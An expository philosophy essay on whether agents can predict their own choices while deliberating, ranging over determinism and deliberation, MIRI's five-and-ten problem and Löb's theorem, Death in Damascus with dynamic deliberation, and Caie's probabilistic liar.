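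White turns this into a rule against opportunism. People may choose a second-best option because they expect to fail at the best one, but only for reasons that don't count against the best one. The rule would let Procrastinate decline so that the book gets a review, since this is also a reason for him to write one, but not so that he can have a free month, which he would have to give up to write it. Similarly, if Ana expects to refuse eventually, she may tell her colleague at once so that someone else can help with the bid, but not so that she can get to bed earlier.

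The rule misses some suspicious cases. White describes Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet, reasoning that if she starts again she will have saved $10. Saving money is compatible with quitting, so the rule allows her to keep the packet. But having cigarettes in the house makes her more likely to fail. White is unsure whether to add another rule for such cases or just to point out that throwing away the packet has the higher expected value.

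### Committing oneself against the odds

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, think that even a cautious forecast of one's own effort is the wrong kind of thought for someone making a decision. In their version of the marathon, a runner has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place through the lottery. If she gets one and nothing else prevents her from running, she has an 80 per cent chance of going through with it. A bookmaker would treat the two figures alike and multiply them, putting her overall chance of running at 64 per cent. The runner can't treat them alike, because she can sensibly decide to run *if* she gets a place, but a decision to run if she runs would be empty.

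She also can't make her decision depend on whether she still feels like running on the day, because if her plan is to run unless she changes her mind, she hasn't really decided to run. An injured ankle would give her a reason to stay at home, but merely wanting to sleep in would not.

Marušić and Schwenkler argue that she gets into difficulty if she treats the second 80 per cent as a forecast. She would conclude from her practical reasoning that she will run, but from her calculation that she may not. She would have to say, "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't." They think she should instead use the evidence in planning. Since it shows that running will be hard, she should ask whether it is worth the effort. If it is, she should find ways to make success more likely, such as joining a training group or spending the week before the race watching *Chariots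 of Fire*.

On this account, she may believe that she will run even if her evidence is not enough to show it, because whether she runs depends on her reasoning about whether to. She still might not *know* that she will. Marušić and Schwenkler compare her to someone who does a long calculation correctly but has evidence that people often make mistakes in such calculations. That evidence prevents the person from knowing the answer, even though they got it right.

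It is easy to sympathise with a runner who says she will run when she is 80 per cent likely to succeed, but harder to accept a similar statement from Procrastinate, who had only a 20 per cent chance of writing his review. The editor who invited him needs a forecast, not an expression of resolve, and can't find another reviewer if he keeps his doubts to himself. Marušić and Schwenkler could reply that he should find a way to make himself write the review, and he should try. But before he agrees to review, he has to judge whether the method will work, which is another prediction about himself.

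### When the prediction and the decision agree

Most of these cases involve people who expect to do something other than what they think best. Hieronymi argues that such cases are misleading about prediction, because we might blame the prediction for interfering with the decision when the real problem is that the person can't rely on their own future choices. The happy cases, where people expect to do what they think best, are a better test of whether prediction itself is a problem.

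An opponent could say that in these cases the confidence comes from having already decided, so Hieronymi looks for someone who is confident but still undecided. Suppose you are wondering whether to adopt a child, and your best friend is sure that you will. You trust your friend's judgement of you and say, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is momentous, and you don't yet see your reasons the way your friend predicts you will. As you gradually come to see them that way, you don't need to set the prediction aside. If anything, you become more impressed by how well your friend knows you.

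In a more fanciful example, you pay neuroscientists to make sure that you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, you decide to stay on the couch but remain confident that the scientists will somehow change your mind. At 7:30, you decide to go for a walk after all. If deliberating about an act prevented you from predicting it, you would have to lose your confidence in the scientists by the time you made that decision. Hieronymi finds this loss of confidence neither natural nor necessary.

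Liu and Price could treat your confidence in these cases like a prediction stored on a phone, which is available to you but has no authority while you decide. This is less convincing in the adoption case, because you might already be making plans based on your friend's prediction, such as looking for a bigger flat. A credence that guides someone's plans does most of what credences normally do. The claim that deliberation excludes prediction therefore fails, though Spohn's point about usefulness still holds, because the credence isn't a reason to adopt.

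That claim is appealing largely because people think a choice must be open and an open outcome can't be certain. Hieronymi replies that "open" can mean either that the outcome depends on your decision or that it is uncertain. When you are deciding whether to do something, you have to regard the outcome as open only in the first sense, because you can also be certain what you will decide. For example, a parent can decide whether to comfort a crying child without seriously imagining walking away.

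Believing that you can't influence an outcome makes deciding pointless, whether the outcome is certain, like death, or uncertain, like the genetic illness in Hieronymi's example. The reasonable response is then to plan around it, which Hieronymi calls the fatalistic attitude. But it would be absurd to take that attitude towards your own wedding merely because you were sure you would go through with it.

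Ana would make that mistake if she told her colleague, "I always refuse, so there's no point in my thinking about it." If she says yes and opens the file, her prediction will have been wrong. Procrastinate can't prove himself wrong so quickly, because after agreeing to the review he must keep choosing to write it for weeks.

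## The determinist who deliberates

Ana could be sure that she will refuse and still think that her answer depends on her decision. It is less clear that she can think this if she accepts determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Suppose she does accept it, and concludes that either accepting or refusing is already closed to her, though she can't tell which. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that someone like this contradicts herself whenever she deliberates:

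1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and believes that she can do B.
2. Someone who accepts determinism, and thinks that it rules out alternatives, believes that one of the two acts is not open to her.
3. So when she deliberates, she believes that she can do A, that she can do B, and that she can't do one or the other.
4. These three beliefs cannot all be true.

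*Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan, 1986) quotes van Inwagen's conclusion that anyone who rejects free will faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

The first premise needs the most support. Van Inwagen imagines someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. This person can deliberate about which door to try, but apparently not about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen's explanation is that the person doesn't believe of each door that they can leave by it. If he is right, Ana is always in the same position, because she believes that all but one of her options are unavailable to her.

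Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, adds the case of a room with only one door. Someone is wondering whether to leave when he hears a click that may or may not have been the lock. He doesn't believe he is locked in, but van Inwagen thinks he can no longer try to decide whether to leave, only whether to try the door or whether to leave if it turns out to be open. This requirement seems too strict. James, who walked to work down Oxford Street, could choose his route without believing the street was open. Chevarie-Cossette concludes from such cases that rational deliberators need only *lack* the belief that one of their options is closed. This weaker requirement still creates a problem for Ana, because she has that belief.

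### Giving up part of the theory

Ana could restore consistency by giving up determinism, as van Inwagen does. He believes the outcome of deliberation is undetermined yet sometimes up to us, though he admits he has no idea how. Suppose an impulse in Jane's brain reaches a fork, and she will confess a lie if it goes left and stay silent if it goes right. If nothing determines which way it goes, it is hard to see how that could be up to Jane. Van Inwagen accepts this mystery because he thinks the alternatives are more mysterious.

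It would be odd for Ana to follow him merely to make her beliefs consistent, because her need to make decisions is poor evidence about whether the laws of nature allow more than one future.

She could instead keep believing in determinism and become a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can have alternatives even if determinism is true. On a simple version of this view, an act is open to her as long as she would do it if she chose to, even if it is already determined that she won't choose to. Van Inwagen objects that nobody can do anything about the distant past, or about the fact that it leads, by the laws of nature, to what people do now. It seems to follow that nobody can do anything about what they do now. A compatibilist has to reject this inference, which van Inwagen finds almost impossible to doubt.

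But compatibilists can be consistent even if they are wrong. As Chevarie-Cossette points out, someone can reasonably believe a false theory, and a determinist who believes she has alternatives doesn't contradict her beliefs by deliberating. The argument therefore applies only to people who deny that they have alternatives, whom Chevarie-Cossette calls leeway sceptics. Ana is one of them, and she shouldn't give up that view unless she finds a fault in the reasoning that persuaded her.

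### Ignorance and efficacy

Kapitan would reject the first premise. On his account, people regard an act as open when they presume that they would do it if and only if they chose to, and that nothing they believe settles whether they will do it. Neither presumption conflicts with determinism.

Kapitan's example is Nadia, who is buying ice cream. She would eat chocolate if she chose to, but it gives her a rash, and she believes that her fear of the rash will cause her not to choose it. She therefore doesn't deliberate about chocolate, which leaves 32 flavours. Suppose an astrologer tells her that the stars already rule out her choosing one of these, but doesn't say which, and she believes it. If deliberating required her to believe that every choice was still undetermined, she would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, since Nadia is hungry, has preferences, and will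 get a flavour only by choosing it.

The astrologer rules out only one flavour in 32, so even someone who agreed with van Inwagen about the two doors might accept that Nadia can deliberate. A determinist who denies alternatives believes 31 of the flavours are closed to her. Kapitan thinks this determinist can deliberate too, and suspects that people disagree partly because of an ambiguity. "She doesn't believe that her choice is determined" can mean either that she has no belief about what determines it or that she believes nothing does. Deliberating about a flavour may require her not to believe that anything already determines whether she will choose *that* flavour. But this doesn't require her to believe her choice is undetermined, which would contradict determinism.

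Gregg Caruso, in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, defends a similar view using two conditions from Derk Pereboom:

- Epistemic openness: the agent is not certain that she will do either act, or that she won't, and she doesn't believe that either would conflict with anything she treats as settled.
- Deliberative efficacy: she believes that if she deliberated and judged one of the acts to be best, then under normal conditions she would do it on that basis, and she believes the same about the other act.

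The openness condition resembles the weak thesis about act credences, and Hieronymi's examples of people who are sure what they will decide count against it. The efficacy condition matters more here because it explains the two-door example. The man in the room doesn't know which door he will leave by, so he meets the openness condition. But he fails the efficacy condition, because he believes that if he judged it best to leave by the locked door, he would stay in the room. Ana meets it, because she believes that she would accept if she judged accepting best and refuse if she judged refusing best. If determinism is true, only one of these judgements was ever going to occur, but she can still believe that either would lead to the matching act.

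Levy thinks that defenders of the deliberating determinist must not only prove consistency but also show that her belief in determinism does not put great psychological strain on her. Levy argues that earlier examples failed to show this. The demand is fair, because beliefs can be consistent and still be very hard to keep in mind while making a choice. If Ana could deliberate only by forgetting about determinism, the proof of consistency would be of little use to her.

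*A Note on Determinism and Deliberation* (Pećnjak and Anić 2026) quotes a case from Levy. Sally is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. She also knows that the unlocked door is the one a perfectly accurate predictor has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on her deliberation. The case is useful because Sally, like van Inwagen's man, believes that one door is locked, yet she can expect that whichever door she chooses will open.

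Pećnjak and Anić reply that Sally might as well grab a handle without thinking, since the door she goes for is bound to be the unlocked one. That is true if she only wants to get out. But if one door led to a garden and the other to a car park, she would have a reason to consider which she preferred. They also argue that nobody deliberates in a deterministic world, because deliberation requires a control over one's thoughts that determinism rules out. This depends on their definition of deliberation. Whatever one calls it, Ana would still be weighing the bid against her evening and would still want to know whether she could do so consistently.

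Van Inwagen tried to state the link between deliberation and freedom in a way that people could accept whatever they thought about determinism: nobody can deliberate about an act without believing it possible for them to perform it. Levy argues in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* that even this is wrong. Sally's case suggests one reason a neutral version is hard to find. She believes that leaving by either door is possible if "possible" means that she would succeed if she chose that door, but not if it means that the door is unlocked as things stand. The principle is plausible on the first reading, but only the second would create a problem for determinists.

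### Betty's buttons

In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Yishai Cohen offers a counterexample to accounts like Pereboom's. Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to send the money to Oxfam. She believes that a team of neuroscientists has already tossed a coin to determine which she will press, and that they will briefly make her more or less selfish so that she decides accordingly. She believes they won't change her judgement about which button is best to press, but that she will press the one they have picked whatever she judges. She doesn't know which button they have picked.

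Cohen argues that Betty meets all the proposed conditions and still can't rationally deliberate. He compares her to Alex, who is watching billiards on television. The player's next shot will pocket one ball or another. Alex can't influence the shot, and so can't deliberate about which ball to let fall. Betty likewise can't influence the coin toss that settles which button she presses. Dana Nelkin, who thinks that determinists can deliberate, shares the intuition that someone who expects such manipulation can't deliberate.

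Cohen then changes Betty's beliefs step by step. In the second case, she believes neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life. In the third, she believes her community's training determined how she reasons, and in the fourth, she believes the cause is just the past and the laws of nature. Cohen sees no relevant difference between any two neighbouring cases, so if Betty can't deliberate in the first, no determinist can deliberate.

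Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate in all four cases. Alex contributes nothing to what happens on the billiard table, whereas the causes of Betty's action pass through her own decision. Cohen anticipates this reply and considers it ad hoc to make an exception for the agent's own decisions. It doesn't seem ad hoc, since people deliberate in order to make decisions. But Caruso's reply doesn't explain why Betty should weigh her debts against the needs of Oxfam's beneficiaries when her conclusion won't affect which button she presses.

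It seems better to agree with Cohen about the first case and deny that Betty meets the efficacy condition. She meets it as worded only because it says "under normal conditions", and she believes that her conditions are not normal. The man with two doors could meet it in the same way, because under normal conditions doors open. Cohen also considers a version that requires only that she *might* act on her judgement under actual conditions. The man meets that version too, because for all he knows, he might get out by whichever door he judges best. If the condition is weak enough for Betty to meet it, it no longer explains the case of the two doors.

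An ordinary determinist like Ana may worry that she will refuse out of habit even if she judges it best to accept, but she still believes that her judgement makes some difference to what she will do. If Betty believes the same of her own judgement in the fourth case, that case differs from the first in a way that matters, and if she doesn't, it is not a case of ordinary determinism. This reply does not depend on whether other people are doing the manipulating. Replies that do face a good objection from Cohen, that it would be strange if Betty became able to deliberate on learning that the neuroscientists were zombies with no conscious intentions.

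Widerker argues in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* that Pereboom still can't explain why deliberation is irrational in one kind of case and appropriate in another. The explanation suggested here is that the cases differ in whether the agent's judgement makes a difference, but this works only if "normal conditions" cannot exclude obstacles that the agent knows about.

### Deciding without alternatives

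Chevarie-Cossette has a different objection, about decisions. It would be odd to decide, "I shall swim this afternoon, though I can't." Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim and believes, without knowing which, that she can't do one of them. If she decides to run, she may predict that she will and infer that running was the option open to her. But for a moment, before she makes that inference, she has decided to do something that, as far as she knows, she may well be unable to do.

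The problem lasts longer if she doubts that she will carry out her decision. Suppose she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects she won't. Since she believes people can do only what they do, she must also suspect that she *can't*. Someone who believed in alternatives could expect to fail without thinking success was impossible. The determinist's inference is awkward for Ana, whose record suggests that she will refuse. If she is 0.9 confident that she will refuse, she should be 0.9 confident that she can't accept.

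A sceptic could answer that decisions require only a belief in efficacy. Chevarie-Cossette replies that this amounts to saying people can do whatever they would do if they decided to. In that sense of "can", people often can do things they don't do, so leeway scepticism is false. The sceptic might then use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for moral responsibility, but Chevarie-Cossette considers this ad hoc.

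Caruso makes a similar distinction, with good reason. He argues that deliberating requires only that the agent's decision help to cause the act, whereas deserving blame requires more. On Chevarie-Cossette's own explanation, the remark about swimming is odd because decisions help people to plan, and a plan to do the impossible is useless. But if deciding to swim would get Skye into the water, she can plan to swim, whatever determined her decision.

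### Living with the contradiction

Those who find these replies unconvincing may conclude that determinists can't help contradicting themselves. Van Inwagen takes this possibility seriously because people who never tried to decide what to do would starve in the wild, so evolution might have forced a belief in free will on us, whether or not that belief is true or even consistent. He suspects that people who say they reject free will are usually wrong about their own beliefs. Others may hold contradictory beliefs on two "levels", rejecting free will in theory while believing in it in everyday life. He adds that if we believe in free will only because we couldn't survive otherwise, our belief is no evidence that it exists.

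Chevarie-Cossette, who has some sympathy for leeway scepticism, thinks that if leeway scepticism is true, we have to choose between a false belief and an irrational practice. Giving up deliberation would be worse, since it is so useful. Sceptics could say that this kind of irrationality doesn't matter much, but they would then have little to say to someone who believed in alternatives because the belief made her happy.

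An unavoidable belief may not be a belief. Helton argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that a person's state counts as a belief only if they can revise it in response to relevant counter-evidence. A state that they can't revise in this way is something else, such as a supposition or a pretence. If Helton is right and Ana can't stop taking both answers to be open, however strong the evidence, she doesn't believe that they are, and she has no contradictory belief to tolerate. She might still feel the strain that concerns Levy.

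### What a deliberator believes

Determinists' reports of their own beliefs are some evidence of what they believe, but not conclusive evidence. Caruso reports choosing clothes one morning while believing in determinism, and is more certain of both facts than of any argument that they conflict. He adds that if someone believes that they believe something, that seems to be enough for them to believe it. This is doubtful, since people can be wrong about their own minds. Kapitan more cautiously counts determinists' denials as some evidence that they have no contrary belief, but admits that proving someone lacks a belief is notoriously hard.

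Van Inwagen relies on behaviour, claiming that someone who deliberates thereby "manifests" a belief that each act is possible. But Ana would weigh the bid against her evening in much the same way if she believed only that her judgement would make a difference, or if she merely assumed for practical purposes that both answers were open. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a similar difficulty with people who speak as if they believe one thing and act as if they believe another. To say which they believe, one has to decide whether belief is tied mainly to speech or to action.

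A better method is to change one belief at a time and see whether the person can still deliberate. The man with two doors doesn't know which door he will leave by, but he can't deliberate about it, so ignorance is not enough for deliberation. Sally can deliberate even though she believes one of her doors is locked, so deliberation doesn't require believing that both are unlocked. These cases support the efficacy condition, although they depend on intuitions that not everyone shares.

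They also show only what deliberation requires, not what it produces. Ana probably believed that her judgements affect her actions long before her colleague asked for help. To find out whether deliberating also leads her to believe that both answers are open, one would have to see whether she relies on that belief for anything else. If she decides to accept and later blames herself for not refusing, because she thinks she could have, she probably does believe it. If she goes straight back to saying that she could only ever have accepted, without blaming herself or regretting the alternative, she more likely just assumed that both were open while she made up her mind.

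## Beliefs about oneself that make themselves true or false

Ana believes that her judgement will affect what she does, but her prediction could affect it too. If she tells her colleague there is no point in thinking about the bid because she always refuses, she will refuse, and her prediction will come true because she acted on it. Other predictions tend to make themselves false, as when becoming sure of doing one thing gives someone a reason to do another. In both cases the agent can't simply base the belief on the facts, because the facts depend partly on what the agent believes.

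### The five-dollar bill

MIRI, a research institute that works on the theory of artificial agents, describes an easy choice that a program can get wrong. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings, and it searches for proofs about what will happen if it takes each bill. If it finds a proof that taking $5 would bring more than taking $10, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, the program always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

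The explanation involves a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It seems harmless to say of any statement P that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb showed that a formal system containing arithmetic can prove this about P only if it can also prove P itself. With □X for "X is provable", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P". If S is provable, the system can prove both S and that S is provable, and therefore P. By the supposition, P is then true. So the system has shown that if S is provable, then P. This is S itself, so the system has proved S, and P follows. *Inference* pairs the theorem with Curry's paradox, in which a similar sentence, "if this sentence is true, then P", seems to establish any P.

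For the program, let P be "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the program finds a proof that $5 is better, and takes $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take $10. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program knows its own code, so it can prove this.
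5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
6. It finds the proof and takes $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. But the program mistakenly treats the second half of P, which is true only because the program won't take $10, as information about what it would get for taking $10. MIRI calls this a spurious proof. Benja Fallenstein noticed the problem first, according to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The post describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives about which action is best. Someone malicious can make this agent choose badly without telling it anything false.

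Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program must eventually stop searching for one. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for agents with limited resources. Self-reference is useful there because programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

The program may act on a spurious proof even without the rule that makes $10 the default. Suppose it instead looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever they show. It will take $10, since it can easily prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if its surroundings become harder to predict, the ordinary proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so it may find a spurious one first.

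A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. A program that is certain it won't take $10 can't calculate how likely any result is if it does, because the calculation comes to 0 ÷ 0. If it allows a small chance of taking the $10, it gets an answer, but the answer may be absurd. MIRI imagines an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The agent expects going right to be disastrous, because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so. If it goes left for that reason, its choice isn't based on anything about the paths themselves.

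Agents that learn from experience can also keep making the worse choice. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time, somewhat like a market in which traders bet on what is true. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes such an agent choosing between $5 and $10. The trader with most of the money bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes $10, and the bet is called off if the agent takes $5. Because of the trader's wealth, the agent believes the bet and takes $5, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time.

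### Making every act possible

It would not be enough for the agent to ignore proofs about what it will do. In the comments on abramdemski and Scott Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant gives the example of twins who run the same program and each choose between $5 and $10, but get nothing unless they choose the same amount. Even if each twin ignores proofs about itself, it can still prove by Löb's theorem that the other takes $5, so taking $10 would bring nothing. It can also prove that their choices will match, which makes $10 look better. If the program resolves such contradictions by taking $5, both twins take $5.

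Under a more promising repair, the "chicken rule", the agent does whatever it has proved it won't do. If it proves that it won't take $10, it immediately takes $10. As long as its proofs are sound, it will never find such a proof, since finding one would make the conclusion false. It therefore can't show that $10 brings nothing by first showing that it won't take $10. Garrabrant comments that, given enough time, this agent will prove that each bill is worth its face value. The rule has a similar effect to the weak version of the crowding-out thesis, because the agent can never be certain that it will reject any particular option.

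The rule was designed for a system that proves all the consequences of anything it proves. A program that searches less systematically might fail to prove "I take $5" but still prove "I take $5, and 1 + 1 = 2". As Garrabrant points out, the program could use the longer statement to complete the loop without triggering the rule. The rule is also dangerous if the agent's reasoning is ever unsound, because an agent that wrongly proved it would not drink petrol would have to drink it.

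The other fix is for the agent to act at random occasionally, so that it learns what each bill is worth. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat the random occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. MIRI suggests having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

An obvious fault of random experimentation is that some acts are disastrous or irreversible. An agent that switches itself off as an experiment can't use what it learns. A less obvious fault is that doing something unpredictably can have different consequences from doing it regularly. In MIRI's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would excuse it as an anomaly. But if the applicant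 concludes that stealing is profitable and becomes a regular thief, the interviewer will notice and won't hire them.

*Two Major Obstacles* gives a version with the two bills. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take $5. The predictor can't foresee random choices, so when the agent experiments by choosing at random, the larger reward doesn't depend on which bill it takes, and taking $10 earns more. The agent learns to take $10 almost every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent loses the larger reward.

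People don't seem to have trouble taking the $10. If you know that you will take it and ask yourself what would happen if you didn't, you may think something silly, such as "I'd have to be blind", but you still take the $10. MIRI admits that nobody quite understands how people manage this. But people can have a slower version of the learning problem. If Ana always refuses late work because she expects it to ruin the following day, she will never find out whether it does. She could accept once to see, but that wouldn't show her what happens to people who usually say yes, whose colleagues may start asking every night.

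### Death in Damascus

The program's belief that it will take $5 leads it to take $5. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978, a man's belief about where he will go gives him a reason to go somewhere else. He meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death will go to the city listed in an appointment book, which is based on a prediction made weeks ago of where the man will be. The man will die if and only if he is in the city where Death goes.

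Suppose the prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Survival is worth 1 to him, death is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo reduces the value of either outcome by 0.16.

What he should do depends on whether he treats his choice as evidence of what is in the book. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the two main views. Under evidential decision theory, people judge each act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that they do it. The man has a 10 per cent chance of surviving whether he stays or leaves, so staying is worth 0.1, leaving is worth 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, and he should stay. Under causal decision theory, people consider only what their acts can cause. The man can't change what is already in the book, so he should use his present credences about it, which depend on what he expects to do.

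Let p be his credence that he will leave. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Staying saves him if the book names Aleppo, so staying is worth 0.1 + 0.8p. Leaving saves him if it names Damascus, so leaving is worth 1 − (0.1 + 0.8p) − 0.16 = 0.74 − 0.8p.

| Credence in leaving | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.74 | Leave |
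| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.58 | Leave |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.26 | Stay |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.06 | Stay |

If he is sure he will stay, he should leave, and if he is sure he will leave, he should stay. The two acts are equally good only when 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.74 − 0.8p, which makes p equal to 0.4. (On the crowding-out thesis, he has no such credence while he is deciding, so these sums don't describe him.)

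### Deliberation as movement

Most decision theorists treat a choice as a single calculation from fixed beliefs. In the "dynamic deliberation" of Skyrms (1990), people's beliefs change as they deliberate. When leaving looks better, the man becomes somewhat more confident that he will leave, adjusts his credence about the book, and calculates again instead of leaving at once. He learns from the direction of his own thinking, without making any new observations.

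Skyrms requires that deliberation "seek the good", which means people become more confident of an act only if it looks better than their present overall prospects. Many rules satisfy this requirement. Suppose the man raises his credence in leaving by half the amount by which leaving currently looks better than staying. If he starts at 0.2, leaving looks better by 0.32, so he moves to 0.36. He then moves to 0.392, then 0.3984, and gets ever closer to 0.4. At 0.4, neither act looks better, so he has no reason to change his credence and is at an equilibrium.

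He won't reach it if he reacts too strongly. If he moves by 1.25 times the difference instead of half, he alternates between 0.2 and 0.6 forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this but will settle down under plausible conditions, such as when the adjustments shrink over time.

If he does reach a credence of 0.4 in leaving, he still has to either leave or stay. Frank Arntzenius treats acting in this state as performing a mixed act, in effect leaving with a probability of 0.4. But Schwarz points out that Skyrms's model describes only the man's credences at the end of deliberation, and doesn't include a state of indecision that some chancy process then resolves. Armendt advises him to pick one option, as people do when two options are tied.

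But the tie disappears once he picks. If he settles on staying and notices that he has, he should be 90 per cent confident that Death is coming to Damascus, and will wish he had left. Armendt accepts this regret as unavoidable, since the agent would have felt it in Aleppo too. It is harder to accept that the agent valued each act at 0.42 at the equilibrium, when people who stay get 0.1 on average and people who leave get −0.06. If the predictions are right 90 per cent of the time about people who deliberate this way, they must usually be right about how such people break ties.

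Someone could make money from this difference. *Death in Damascus* considers an agent that never updates its beliefs while choosing. It chooses a city and at the same time pays $1 for a ticket worth $11 if it survives. Then it realises that it will almost certainly die, and sells the ticket back for a cent. Skyrms's deliberator is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. At the equilibrium, the man thinks he would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving if he stayed, which would make the ticket worth $4.62. Once he has decided to stay, he values it at only $1.10.

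Arif Ahmed's objection involves a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to choose the man's city by tossing a coin that even Death can't predict. Suppose travel is free and the man considers the two cities equally likely to be in the book. By causal decision theory, he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so he shouldn't pay for the coin. But only 10 per cent of people who choose for themselves survive, compared with half of those who use the coin. *Dicing with death* replies that Ahmed ignores how deliberation changes the man's beliefs. If this argument inclined him to stay, leaving would start to look better, so he can't rationally settle on either city. The only equilibrium is to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to use the coin. The correction is fair, but the man still turns down the coin, which was the part of the advice that seemed wrong.

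Andy Egan thinks cases like these refute causal decision theory. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Mary initially doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, and causal decision theory favours shooting. Egan finds shooting plainly irrational. Armendt replies that as Mary becomes inclined to shoot, she gets evidence that she has the lesion, and the theory then favours not shooting. On his account, Egan relies on an earlier verdict based on beliefs Mary no longer has. This answers the charge that the theory tells her to shoot when she expects to miss. But if she keeps deliberating, she reaches a point where the theory rates shooting and not shooting equally, and Egan's intuition was that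 only one of them is rational. Armendt suspects that people have this intuition because they follow the deliberation for one step and then stop.

Defenders of Skyrms's approach also disagree about whether people have to reach the equilibrium before acting. Arntzenius thinks ideally rational people are always in equilibrium. Jim Joyce argues that people should use all the free information they can get before they choose, and each round of deliberation provides more until they reach equilibrium. Armendt thinks people may act on their current beliefs at any point, since deliberation takes time and is rarely free. This seems right for most people, though it means what the man should do may depend on when he stops thinking. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon calls the proper causalist response to such instability an open problem.

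### A belief with no resting place

Hilary Greaves has studied similar cases in which people are deciding only what to believe. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) discusses several of them. In one, a climber has to jump across a chasm. He jumps better the more confident he is, and his chance of succeeding always equals his credence that he will succeed. The difficulty is that he has too many good answers, because every credence matches the chance. In another, Alice is up for promotion, but her boss dislikes confident people. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x, so her only good answer is 0.5, where the two match.

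Now suppose the boss promotes Alice if her credence is below 0.5 and not otherwise. If her credence is 0.3, she will get the promotion, so she should be more confident. If it is 0.7, or exactly 0.5, she won't get it, so she should be less confident. In the earlier version she could settle at 0.5 because her chance changed gradually, but here it jumps from 1 to 0 at that point.

Michael Caie published the best-known argument about such cases in 2013. It uses a proposition C that is true exactly when a certain person's credence in C is below 0.5. Bowen calls such a proposition the probabilistic liar, after the liar paradox about the sentence "this sentence is not true". C refers to itself, but Alice's promotion raises the same problem without self-reference.

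Caie argues that someone who knows her own credences can't have coherent credences about C. Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, so her credences in C and in not-C would have to add up to 1.

1. Suppose her credence in C is below 0.5. She knows this, so she is more than 0.5 confident that her credence in C is below 0.5. But that is what C states, so her credence in C is above 0.5, which contradicts the supposition.
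2. Suppose instead that her credence in C is at least 0.5. She knows this too, so she is more than 0.5 confident that her credence in C is at least 0.5, which is what not-C states. Her credences in C and not-C then add up to more than 1, so they are incoherent.

The first case is impossible and the second is incoherent. An earlier version of the argument, in Caie's *Paradox and Belief* (2011), used a threshold of 0.9, so the argument doesn't depend on the threshold being 0.5.

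### Whether incoherence is more accurate

One could take the argument to show that rational people can't always know their own credences. Caie instead gives up coherence, and supports this with a measure of accuracy that philosophers normally use to defend coherence. The measure is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), so a lower total means greater accuracy.

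| Credence in C | Credence in not-C | Is C true? | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | about 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | No | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

For a coherent person with credence c in C, the score is 2(1 − c)² if c is below 0.5 and 2c² otherwise, so it is never below 0.5. The incoherent credences in the last row score 0.25, which is the best possible score. They also fit what the person knows about herself, since her credence in C is 0.5 and she is certain that it is not below 0.5. Caie concludes that rationality can require incoherence.

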